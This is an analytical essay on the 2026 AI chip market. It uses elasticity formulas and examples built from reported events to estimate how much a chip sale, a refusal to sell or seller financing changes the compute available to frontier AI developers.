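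The exact size of the rent increases is doubtful. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites the same two firms for increases of 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200. It may have mixed up two measures, because its lowest and highest figures, 9% and 143%, match the range that Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents stood above a normal depreciation path. Price trackers also differ on the start of the year. Ornn's B200 rents fell by up to 23% in the first quarter, while an index from Silicon Data rose by about 15% between January and mid-March. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised H100 price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, when an index of transactions stood at $2.74. Still, a four-year-old chip rents for more than it did in January, which is good evidence that buyers can't get enough new ones.

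TSMC's refusals are better evidence. In January 2026 it turned down requests for more production from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which wanted to make more of Google's TPUs, according to Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. Wei had said that demand for TSMC's most advanced chips was about three times what it could make. In June he said again that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply, according to Wang (2026), *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. At a ceremony in Arizona in December, he joked that he had no more wafers to share, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked for some when she spoke on stage, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*.

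Executives have reasons to talk up a shortage, since doing so reassures investors and prepares customers for higher prices. But TSMC gave up revenue, at least for now, when it refused those orders. Nvidia also acted on its worries, raising its commitments to buy components and capacity from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. Tom's Hardware reported that multi-year memory contracts accounted for most of the latest increase.

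### Talk of a glut in November 2026

At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' summary of the report, *AI算力市場變天*, quotes an executive at one AI company as saying that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks. The summary also says that at an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

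SpaceX, the company behind SpaceXAI, cut its asking price for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. It also began looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic was renting. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) noted that neither company had confirmed that Anthropic would let the lease lapse, and that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said Anthropic wanted more capacity. Analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid, and didn't see the cut as a price collapse.

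More broadly, rents dipped after a steep climb. Parekh reports that Ornn's index had fallen 24% for the B300 since mid-October, and 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200 since early November. B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that customers in India renewing one-year H100 contracts faced increases of 50% to 70%, and that some were signing for three years to protect themselves.

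World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* relays the news site TechCrunch's explanation that the surplus might come from poorly distributed capacity rather than weak demand, since rental indices had stayed fairly stable. Some start-ups rented more than they needed during the shortage and now want to resell the excess. However, the indices mostly cover neoclouds and provide little information about the hyperscalers, which dominate demand. There were also signs that overall spending on AI had stopped growing.

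A surplus of chips for rent can exist alongside a shortage of new ones. In October TSMC still reported more AI demand than it could meet, and Wei saw no sign of demand slowing, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). If rental prices kept falling for several months, cloud companies would presumably order fewer chips, and the factories would have some spare capacity. By early December 2026, supply had eased in parts of the rental market, but there was little sign of this in wafers or memory.

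### What one more order does to total output

Economists use elasticities to measure how strongly sellers and buyers react to prices. Let e_s be the percentage by which supply rises when the price goes up by 1%, and |e_d| the percentage by which demand falls.

Suppose a salesperson persuades somebody to want one more chip. The price rises slightly. Manufacturers respond by making a little more, in proportion to e_s, and other buyers respond by taking a little less, in proportion to |e_d|. Between them they have to provide the one extra chip, so the manufacturers' share of it is

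rise in output = e_s / (e_s + |e_d|)

The rest comes from buyers who have dropped out. Now suppose that one chip disappears from supply, perhaps because of a fire at a packaging plant. The price rises again and other manufacturers replace part of the loss, which leaves

fall in output = |e_d| / (e_s + |e_d|)

As an illustration, suppose the price elasticity is 0.1 for supply and 0.9 for demand. If salespeople create new demand for 1,000 chips, manufacturers make 100 more and other buyers give up 900. If a fire destroys 1,000 chips, manufacturers elsewhere make 100 more, so the total falls by 900. In a market like this, losing chips lowers the total nine times as much as creating demand for the same number raises it.

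| Situation | e_s | Size of e_d | Effect of persuading a buyer to want one more | Effect of losing one unit of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply slow to respond, buyers sensitive to price | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.90 |
| Neither side responds much | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Plenty of idle chips | 9 | 0.9 | +0.91 | −0.09 |

Persuasion can still increase chip production when supply elasticity is low, if demand is also inelastic. In the second row, buyers want chips at almost any price, so an order for one more chip raises the price until manufacturers make half a chip more. But the |e_d| in the formula covers every buyer, not only the frontier developers of 2026 that this row may seem to describe. It includes phone makers and universities if they compete for the same wafers, and many of them stop buying at a much lower price than OpenAI does.

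A company that refuses to sell chips to one developer and sells them to another doesn't reduce supply. At most it removes one buyer's demand, which lowers output by 0.1 per chip in the first row, and only if that buyer gives up instead of ordering elsewhere. The second formula applies only to acts that make chips unavailable to everyone, such as closing a production line that nobody else can take over. A signed contract doesn't count as persuasion if the customer had already decided to buy and was only choosing between suppliers, because the salesperson added no demand.

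There seems to be no published estimate of either elasticity for AI chips. CNAS calls the supply chain inelastic in the short term but gives no number. Good price data are also new. S&P Global Energy began publishing daily GPU rental prices only in late 2026, and said differences in chips, providers and contracts make the cost of comparable capacity hard to evaluate.

Dividing growth in shipments by growth in prices doesn't give the supply elasticity either, because manufacturers had planned most of the 2026 capacity in advance and would have made those chips whatever happened to rents. A real estimate would count only the extra chips they made because prices rose. JPMorgan estimates that chip shipments rose about 61% in 2026, and H200 rents rose 160% by October, so the division gives almost 0.4. The true figure for a single year is probably well below that, and the 0.1 in the example is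 a guess in that range.

### When sellers ration

Both formulas assume that the price rises until buyers want exactly as many chips as manufacturers make, but TSMC doesn't price that way. According to CNAS, it reserves capacity for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even at a lower price. Maruccia reports in *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only* that Apple and Nvidia get much of the 3-nanometre output and that many other companies can't secure production at all. Long contracts tie up much of the rest, so extra capacity can be, in CNAS's words, "unavailable at any price".

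Suppose TSMC can make 100 wafers at the price it has chosen and customers want 300. If a chip designer's salespeople win enough new business to raise demand to 301, TSMC still makes 100. The order lengthens the queue but doesn't change the price, so nobody has a new reason to make more this year, and the sale affects only which buyer gets the chips. The effect of persuasion therefore falls from 0.1 to zero, and the effect of lost production rises from 0.9 to 1 because no price increase leads other factories to replace the lost output.

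The figure of 300 may well be too high, because buyers who expect a seller to fill only part of their orders tend to ask for more than they need, as they did during the pandemic. But even if true demand is only 150, the result is the same as long as that is more than TSMC can make.

In practice, prices do rise somewhat during a shortage. TSMC was reportedly considering increases of 5% to 10% for advanced wafers in 2027 and up to 20% for packaging, and customers who want more than their allocation may pay premiums that raise some costs by as much as 25%. These increases are modest given that customers reportedly want three times the available supply. Rental prices move much more freely, which is how small tenants came to pay SpaceX $15 an hour for chips that large tenants got for much less. Higher rents encourage a neocloud to order more from Nvidia, but Nvidia can deliver more only if TSMC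 and the memory makers supply the parts. So during a shortage like that of early 2026, one more order probably added between zero and a tenth of a chip to that year's output. This estimate leaves out whether the order helps to pay for a new factory later.

### When a sale puts idle chips to work

Owners can't store unused computing time, so they would usually rather rent out an idle chip cheaply than leave it off. When chips are idle, supply is very responsive, as in the last row of the table, and a sale can add almost as much working compute as it appears to.

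Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia was holding roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably to sell to Chinese customers once the American government approved the exports. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 with more memory, so that was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than a tenth of what the five largest frontier developers were using. Selling them to a buyer who could install them at once would have put them to use sooner, but it would also have left fewer for Chinese buyers. The world would therefore have gained only the computing time lost while the chips sat idle, not the chips' whole working life.

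Old chips can stay in use when supply is short. Rents for the six-year-old A100 went up in 2026, and Meta said it would keep some older data centres running longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough. A salesperson who rented out A100s that autumn was mostly deciding which customer got them. Renting out a machine that its owner was about to scrap would have added compute, but owners scrap few machines during a shortage.

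Less popular brands had little spare supply either. Amazon had nearly sold out of access to its Trainium2 chips by April 2026, and AMD was asking for more wafers. If a finished chip sits unsold because customers don't want to adapt their software to it, a salesperson who overcomes that reluctance puts it to use. But if the chip hasn't been made yet, TSMC can still give the wafers to a more popular one. Persuading a developer to switch from Nvidia to AMD therefore adds compute only if AMD has finished chips, or firm production slots, that would otherwise have gone to waste.

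The exception mattered most for rented cloud capacity at the end of 2026. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers. One was a well-known company with monthly revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, according to World Journal. A broker who finds a tenant for those servers can increase the compute in use without any new chips.

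How much computing a sale adds depends on how long the machines would otherwise have stood empty. SpaceX was offering its 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, some 23% below the market rate. If a salesperson fills that cluster one month sooner than it would otherwise have filled, the gain is 50,000 chip-months, the same as about 4,200 chips running for a year. With that discount and several weeks' notice, the cluster might not have stayed empty for long. And if the new tenant moves from another cloud whose machines then stand idle, the sale doesn't increase the number of chips in use.

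## Who gets the chips if one seller refuses

When chip factories are already at full capacity, refusing a customer changes who gets the chips but hardly changes how many exist that year. The customer looks for compute elsewhere (substitution), and the seller sells the chips to someone else (displacement). People arguing about chip sales often mention only substitution. "They would just buy from AMD" may be true of the refused customer, but it leaves out whoever buys the seller's chips instead.

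### An example with a fixed total

Suppose that a seller refuses 100 chips to a frontier developer and the world's total stays the same. The developer replaces a share d of them with chips that others would have had. The seller sells the original 100 to new buyers. Of all the chips that change hands, a share f goes to or comes from other frontier developers. With d = 0.7 and f = 0.8:

- The refused developer finds 70 chips and ends up 30 short.
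- Other frontier developers buy 80 of the seller's chips and lose 56 of the 70 that the refused developer found, so they gain 24.
- Everyone else buys 20 and loses 14, a gain of 6.

Frontier developers as a group therefore lose 6 chips. In general,

fall in frontier compute = 100(1 − d) − 100f(1 − d) = 100(1 − d)(1 − f)

| Share replaced (d) | f = 0 | f = 0.4 | f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
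| 0.3 | 70 | 42 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

If a bank buys the refused chips and the replacements come from universities, f is zero and frontier compute falls by 30, five times as much as in the first example. A refusal therefore slows frontier developers most when the other buyers in the queue aren't frontier developers.

Nobody publishes f, but the five largest frontier developers used just under 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share of newly added chips is probably higher. If all five quadrupled their compute in a year, as OpenAI has been doing, while the world's stock tripled, they would take about 57% of the additions. With f = 0.57 and d = 0.7, the fall is about 13 chips.

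The formula uses the same f for the share of refused chips that go to other frontier developers and the share of replacements that come from them, but the two shares can differ. Suppose that 80% of 100 refused chips go to other frontier developers, but only 20% of the 70 replacements come from them, because the refused developer outbids start-ups and universities for rented machines. Other frontier developers gain 80 chips and lose 14, while the refused developer is still 30 short, so frontier developers as a group end up with 36 more chips than if the sale had gone ahead. If the two percentages are swapped, the group ends up with 66 fewer.

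A delay in finding replacement chips also increases the loss of frontier compute. If the developer in the first example needs six months to find its 70 chips, while the seller's chips go to new buyers immediately, frontier compute is down by 20 chips for six months and by 6 after that, an average of 13 over the first year.

### How easily one chip replaces another

The easiest replacement is the same Nvidia chip in a different cloud. Developers write much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and it runs wherever there are Nvidia chips. In *Jensen Huang*, Patel's April 2026 podcast interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Huang described this as one of the company's main advantages, since every large cloud offers its chips.

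Even so, a frontier developer can't use just any cloud. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*, Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said he had found only one neocloud that kept customers' workloads separate well enough for him to consider it. Frontier developers presumably care about this at least as much, because their models are worth stealing. New capacity can also arrive late. The neocloud Nebius fell behind on deliveries to Microsoft at a New Jersey site while it switched from temporary to permanent power.

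Moving to a different make of chip takes more work, because engineers have to rewrite and retune kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. Patel argued that this no longer protects Nvidia much, because its largest customers write their own kernels anyway. OpenAI, for example, uses Triton, a programming language that can also target other makers' chips. Huang, who has an obvious interest in saying so, replied that Nvidia's engineers often make an AI company's software run from 50% faster to three times as fast. If he is right, a developer that switched would need time to get as much out of the new chips, and 100 of them might at first do the work of 60 or 70.

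Models can also suit one kind of hardware better than another. *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the chip research firm's founder, gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its model has components sized for Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200), and TPUs have difficulty running it.

Memory is one reason for such differences. A large model has to be spread across many chips, and it runs best when a fast connection links them. According to *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum post, a group of 256 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs has 49 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has 14 to 20, and a rack of Amazon's Trainium2 chips has 6. A developer that designs a model for the TPU group can't simply move it to Trainium2 racks with the same total arithmetic speed.

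Contracts slow substitution further. Anthropic's April 2026 TPU deal provides capacity only from 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Customers who already have chips also seem reluctant to give them up. Some who renewed multi-year rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). They may have agreed because switching was too much trouble or because they had no alternative.

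Even a developer with perfectly portable software is limited by total chip output, because rival chips need the same wafers, packaging and memory. Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would take 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. If Nvidia refused to sell to a developer, Google could make extra TPUs for it only by getting more of that output, and Nvidia would have no reason to give up its share while other customers were waiting.

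Samsung, which also makes chips to other companies' designs, is a partial alternative to TSMC. It has held early talks with Anthropic about a custom chip, according to AI Central's newsletter post *Sold Out* (2026). But Samsung was rationing some of its production lines by the summer, and a chip still in early talks can't replace an order refused in 2026. Most replacements that year therefore had to come from chips that another customer was using or waiting for, as the example assumes.

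### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta run on

Anthropic has spread its work most widely, training its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips. Maginative's *Anthropic Secures 1M Google TPUs While Keeping Amazon as Primary Training Partner* describes a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips as the centre of the company's training, with TPUs for certain training runs and Nvidia chips where needed. In 2026 Anthropic added SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. It has therefore already done much of the software work that switching requires, and it can move between suppliers sooner than a developer that has used only one.

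Anthropic chose this mix partly for financial reasons. Huang told Patel that Google and Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic early on, and that Anthropic used their compute in return. Nvidia wasn't ready to make investments of that size at the time. He also called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said it accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium. That can't be literally true of TPUs, since Google runs its own models on them, but Anthropic may well account for most of the demand from outside Google.

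OpenAI is, in Huang's words, "vastly Nvidia". It has a deal with AMD, and in August 2026 The Information reported on Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI had designed itself, but neither AMD's chips nor Jalapeño could yet replace most of what it used. OpenAI rents from several companies, so the effect of a refusal depends on who refuses. If CoreWeave turned it away, Microsoft or Oracle could offer the same kind of chip. If Nvidia refused to supply chips for OpenAI's use, it would also have to stop those clouds from renting its chips to OpenAI, which would then have few alternatives of similar size. So d is high if a cloud refuses and much lower if Nvidia does, at least for a year or two.

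Meta both uses Nvidia chips and designs some of its own. Epoch AI, relying mainly on estimates from 2024, attributes most sales of AMD's Instinct line of AI chips to Meta and Microsoft.

Companies that design their own AI chips may still need Nvidia's. Google and Microsoft both design AI chips, yet their clouds already run racks of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation. Huang says most of the Nvidia chips in large clouds serve outside customers, who ask for them. If those customers won't switch, a cloud can't replace Nvidia's chips with its own.

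### Nvidia moves production from the H200 to Vera Rubin

At the end of 2025, customers in China, mostly large technology companies, had ordered about two million H200s from Nvidia, according to a Reuters report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025). Nvidia planned to fill the first orders from its stock of 700,000 and had asked TSMC to make more. In January Washington approved the sales, but Beijing restricted purchases by Chinese companies, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026).

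On 5 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips. The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin* notes that the report relied on two unnamed people and that neither Nvidia nor TSMC immediately responded. CNAS says that OpenAI, Google and other American firms had confirmed orders for the new chips. A person familiar with the decision said that "Nvidia has to move on to what it can achieve with certainty".

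By Nvidia's account, the halt was short. On 17 March Huang announced that Nvidia had licences for many Chinese customers and was restarting H200 manufacturing, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). He said the outlook had changed within a couple of weeks. Observer reports that in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China, about 2% of its revenue.

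Governments had made one group of customers unreliable, but the effect on production was the same as if Nvidia had refused to sell to them, because capacity meant for those customers went to the next buyer. That buyer was often a frontier developer or its cloud supplier, so the case suggests a high f for Nvidia's newest chips. It isn't enough to put a number on f, because no report covers how many wafers moved or whether any moved back when H200 production restarted.

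The switch also shows a weakness in the example, which treats all chips as alike. SiliconANGLE reported that Blackwell Ultra, the generation before Rubin, is more than ten times as fast as the H200. Such ratios depend heavily on the kind of arithmetic, and each newer chip also needs more memory and packaging. But if the same factory capacity yields more computing power making Rubin chips than H200s, cancelling the H200s raised the world's total compute as well as changing who got it. A seller who refuses to supply an older chip could add to frontier compute if the factory then makes newer ones.

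### Google can't meet Meta's demand for Gemini

In the same month, Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the capacity Meta wanted to buy for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Nusca (2026) relayed the story from the Financial Times in *Google*, a Fortune newsletter, at the end of June, when the limits were still in place. Other Google customers had also hit limits, though Meta had asked for far more than most. *Google Limits Meta's Use of its Gemini AI Models, FT Reports*, a Reuters story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, adds that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the account. But Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had told investors in April that Google was "compute-constrained in the near term" and that its cloud revenue would otherwise have been higher.

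Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful content and detect scams because it worked better than Meta's own Llama models. It also used Gemini for customer service, advertisers' chatbots and programming, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots*.

Meta responded with several partial substitutes. It told staff to use fewer tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies meter use. Techzine's *Google restricts Meta's use of Gemini* reports that Meta also postponed or changed some projects, moved work to its own newer model, Muse Spark, and sped up construction of its data centres. Meta had other reasons for some of these changes. In June The Information reported that Meta planned to limit employees' token use because its AI costs had reached billions of dollars, and Meta already wanted to depend less on a competitor.

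Google restricted Meta's access to finished models, so this case is about inference and only indirectly about chips. The shortage still affected a frontier developer's own hardware, because Meta had to find computing power for every moderation task it moved from Gemini to Muse Spark, possibly by taking it from research. Google could use the computing power it didn't sell to Meta for other customers or for its own models.

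Google, the largest owner of AI compute, still needed more. In June it agreed to pay SpaceX, a competitor, $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, which it called "bridge capacity", according to The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026). That is about $11.50 an hour for each chip. The chips moved from one frontier developer to another, as Colossus 1 did when Anthropic rented it. The rental therefore added nothing to frontier developers' total compute, unless SpaceXAI would otherwise have left the chips idle or rented them to a customer that isn't a frontier developer.

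### How Nvidia allocates scarce chips

Who gets the chips next depends on how a seller chooses among its customers. Huang told Patel that Nvidia first works out forecasts with its customers, because both chips and data centres take a long time to build. Customers must then place purchase orders, and Nvidia fills them in the order it receives them, though it may serve a later customer sooner if the earlier one's data centre isn't ready. He said that Nvidia never gives chips to the highest bidder and doesn't raise a price once it has quoted it.

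Outsiders can't check Nvidia's queue for chips, and Nvidia has good reason to present itself as neutral. If it said it had favourites, it would offend most of its customers. Fortune (2024) described customers who saw each chip they received as an advantage for themselves and a disadvantage for their rivals.

Nvidia can also influence who joins the queue. Huang denied that it rations chips to keep neoclouds in business, but he said that CoreWeave wouldn't exist without Nvidia's support. Sequoia Capital's interview with SemiAnalysis's founder describes the funding of neoclouds as a deliberate attempt to keep power spread among many buyers. The two accounts are compatible, because Nvidia may well fill orders in sequence while its funding helps determine which companies have a data centre ready when their turn comes. Mint's *Nvidia’s ‘selective’ funding* reported that Nvidia's finance chief,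 Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that the company would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds.

If Huang's description is accurate, a developer that another supplier has refused can't move up Nvidia's queue by paying more, only by having a powered building ready before the customers ahead of it. To replace the chips quickly, it has to rent. Rented capacity tends to go to whoever pays most, so a well-funded developer will often outbid a university or a small start-up. A refusal could therefore realistically add to frontier compute, at least where the seller's own queue consists mainly of frontier developers.

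### Who leads when the total stays the same

Allocation can change the order of frontier developers even when their combined compute doesn't move. In Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI had 1,743,000 H100-equivalents in use and Anthropic 1,190,000. If compute grows 2.6 times a year, Anthropic would need

ln(1,743,000 / 1,190,000) / ln(2.6) = 0.40 years

or about 146 days, to reach OpenAI's level. Now suppose that 100,000 of OpenAI's H100-equivalents had gone to Anthropic instead. The two would still have had 2,933,000 between them, but the gap would have shrunk to about 92 days.

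How the chips are divided can also change when the world's best model arrives. If 100,000 chips went from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI would reach any given level of compute about 23 days later, and if they went from Anthropic to OpenAI, it would get there about 21 days sooner. The formula with d and f gives zero in both cases because it counts only the total number of chips held by all frontier developers. Like the 3.8 days for 1% more compute, these figures are on the high side.

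If a seller refuses to supply the leading developer, competition from rivals limits how much that can delay the best model. On the same estimates, Google DeepMind was only about 37 days behind OpenAI in compute, so even if OpenAI had received no new chips for months, another developer would soon have reached the same level. The estimate for Google DeepMind is so uncertain that the gap could easily be smaller or even reversed.

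## How orders and seller financing expand later supply

Assuming a fixed supply of chips is reasonable over one year but not over five. The factories that open in 2028 will exist because manufacturers expected, in 2025 and 2026, to sell their output. They based that expectation largely on customers' orders and forecasts, so a sale that adds almost no chips this year can still add some later.

### From a developer's contract to a new factory

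The process starts when a developer commits to compute that doesn't exist yet. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a $100 billion partnership with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of server capacity. Hindustan Times reported that nearly a fifth of it would come online by the end of the year, which left Amazon with more than four gigawatts to plan, build and fill with chips.

Chip designers combine such plans into forecasts and place their own orders. Nvidia had committed $390 billion to components and manufacturing capacity by late October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Of that, $69 billion falls due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year and $118 billion after that. Designers have a commercial reason to commit so early. Liu (2026) reported in *Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals* that customers now choose a supplier partly for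 its ability to secure enough factory capacity.

TSMC then has to decide how much to build. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said the company now starts working with customers at least two to three years in advance. Cloud companies, which are mostly its customers' customers, also ask it directly for capacity.

On this call, Wei admitted he was nervous about whether AI demand was real. He said building too much would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". He had spent three or four months questioning customers and cloud companies, who showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and concluded that they were "very rich". By October he was also considering their data-centre construction and power supply, according to UDN's *台積今年資本支出不變* (2026). An order from a cloud company with cash and a data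 centre that has power probably persuades him more than an equally large one from a start-up that relies on borrowed money.

TSMC's spending shows how slowly such persuasion worked at first. Figures from the call imply that it invested about $30 billion a year during the slump of 2023 and 2024, while memory makers cut back because they were losing money. TSMC's investment then rose to $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year, and by October the plan was $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Some of the increase reflects more expensive equipment, but the plan grew by about $8 billion during those months as customers kept asking for more.

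A new factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan is the clearest case of orders leading to new capacity. TSMC normally adds little capacity for a generation of chips once it has reached its target. NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* reported in October 2026 that demand for 3-nanometre chips had exceeded expectations, so TSMC had decided to build another factory for them. The factory should reach volume production in the first half of 2028.

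Even so, manufacturers' investment responds only partly to rising demand. Hindustan Times reported that the five American hyperscalers planned to invest more than $750 billion in 2026, triple their 2024 spending, while about 50 of the largest hardware makers planned to increase their investment by only half over the same period. TSMC's investment had fallen from around half of its sales in 2022 to a third, partly because its sales had grown so fast.

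Manufacturers were already cautious before the pandemic. CNAS notes that repeated gluts helped reduce the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. It also says a power shortage can hide demand for chips, because a company that expects to run out of electricity orders fewer.

Firm purchase contracts, such as Nvidia's multi-year contracts for memory, move some of the manufacturer's risk to the buyer. A prepayment goes further by giving the manufacturer money for construction before it has anything to sell. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that suppliers might need "assistance in terms of capital" (Osmonbekov, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, 2026). Paying a memory maker to expand directly increases the supply of a scarce input, whereas lending to a chip buyer increases demand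 for it.

Extra orders add less to supply when manufacturers are already building as fast as they can. Wei said in January that TSMC was bringing factory schedules forward as far as possible, and CNAS reports that customers had booked all the capacity of TSMC's fourth Arizona factory before construction began. In that case, another order could affect only what TSMC builds afterwards.

### What an added order does in the long run

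The elasticity formula for one more unit of demand, e_s / (e_s + |e_d|), gave 0.1 extra chips when supply could hardly respond within a year. Over several years manufacturers can build factories, so the supply elasticity is much higher. With illustrative values of 2 for supply and 1 for demand,

rise in output = 2 / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67

In the long run, the effect of losing one unit of supply shrinks from 0.9 to 1 / (2 + 1), or about 0.33, because other manufacturers have time to replace most of it. Creating demand therefore matters more than withdrawing supply, the reverse of the single-year result.

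Nobody seems to have measured these long-run elasticities for AI chips. The increase would be 0.33 if the supply elasticity were 0.5, and 0.83 if it were 5. The formula assumes that manufacturers respond to prices, but TSMC responds mostly to forecasts and keeps its prices fairly steady.

The 0.67 applies only to demand that manufacturers expect to last. A single order for 1,000 chips won't justify a factory that runs for many years, but a customer who will want 1,000 every year might help to. TSMC also builds whole factories at a time, so most individual orders don't change how much capacity it builds, but occasionally one leads it to add a large amount of capacity sooner. The formula gives the average effect over many such orders.

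Chips that arrive late also matter less because they join a much larger stock. Suppose a sale creates demand for 61,000 H100-equivalents, and any chips made as a result go to the five largest frontier developers. That many chips would be 1% of the developers' compute today, the share used in the 3.8-day estimate. If their compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, the same number would be only 0.057% of the total three years later.

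| When the extra chips start work | Extra chips per chip of new demand | Time gained if all 61,000 were extra | Time gained after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same year | 0.1 | 3.8 days | 0.38 days |
| Two years later | 0.67 | 0.56 days | 0.38 days |
| Three years later | 0.67 | 0.22 days | 0.14 days |
| Four years later | 0.67 | 0.08 days | 0.06 days |

With a two-year delay, the larger supply response and the larger stock cancel out almost exactly. After that the delay wins.

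The table somewhat understates the effect of late capacity, because it holds the amount of computing power fixed while chips keep improving. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues gave, the same money buys 3.4 times as much after three years. The gain in the third row then rises from 0.14 days to about half a day. A factory also produces chips for many years. The long-run effect of an order could therefore easily exceed its immediate effect, especially when TSMC is turning orders away and the immediate effect is close to zero.

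### What sellers invest, lend and guarantee

Sellers can also help customers finance their purchases. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period of 2025. How many orders this added depends on what the buyers could have afforded without it.

**OpenAI** has received the largest offers, and their terms have changed substantially since they were first announced. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which promised to fill the resulting data centres with millions of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Smith's *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025). CNA's *Who's paying whom?*, a commentary by academics, reports that the investment was $30 billion by October 2026. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026), a log of such deals, notes that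 $600 billion of Nvidia financing for OpenAI, reported in July, became a signed guarantee of $105 billion in August.

That guarantee covers OpenAI's 20-year leases on nine data-centre buildings in Ohio, which will hold almost entirely Nvidia hardware and draw about 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI doesn't pay the rent, Nvidia may have to pay it. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) explains that the guarantee takes effect one building at a time, as each is ready, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. Nvidia's exposure peaks at $105 billion, then falls as OpenAI pays. As of November, Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees.

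Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, paying $15 billion first, with the rest depending on conditions. In the same agreement, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon, according to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026).

In March, OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month and closed a funding round with $122 billion of committed capital. If that round included all the money from Nvidia and Amazon, other investors committed about $42 billion. Adding a year's revenue at the March rate gives $66 billion, compared with planned compute spending of about $50 billion for 2026. OpenAI could perhaps have bought most of that year's compute without its suppliers' money, though its other costs would have left little to spare. But landlords and lenders would have been much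 harder to persuade to accept contracts lasting eight or twenty years.

Anthropic needed financing from its suppliers more in 2025 than a year later. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud. The combined investment of up to $15 billion was more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the time. By the autumn of 2026, according to Francis, Anthropic was taking in $17 billion a quarter, so customers paid it the same sum in under three months.

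Four days after the Amazon partnership in April 2026, Anthropic said that Google, already an investor and supplier, would invest $40 billion to help it meet its computing needs. Anthropic's commitments have grown even faster than its revenue. Francis reports that Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing shows $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. About half is due before the end of 2030, which is roughly $110 billion a year, compared with current annual revenue of $68 billion. Unless its revenue keeps growing quickly, Anthropic will need outside money to pay for what it has ordered.

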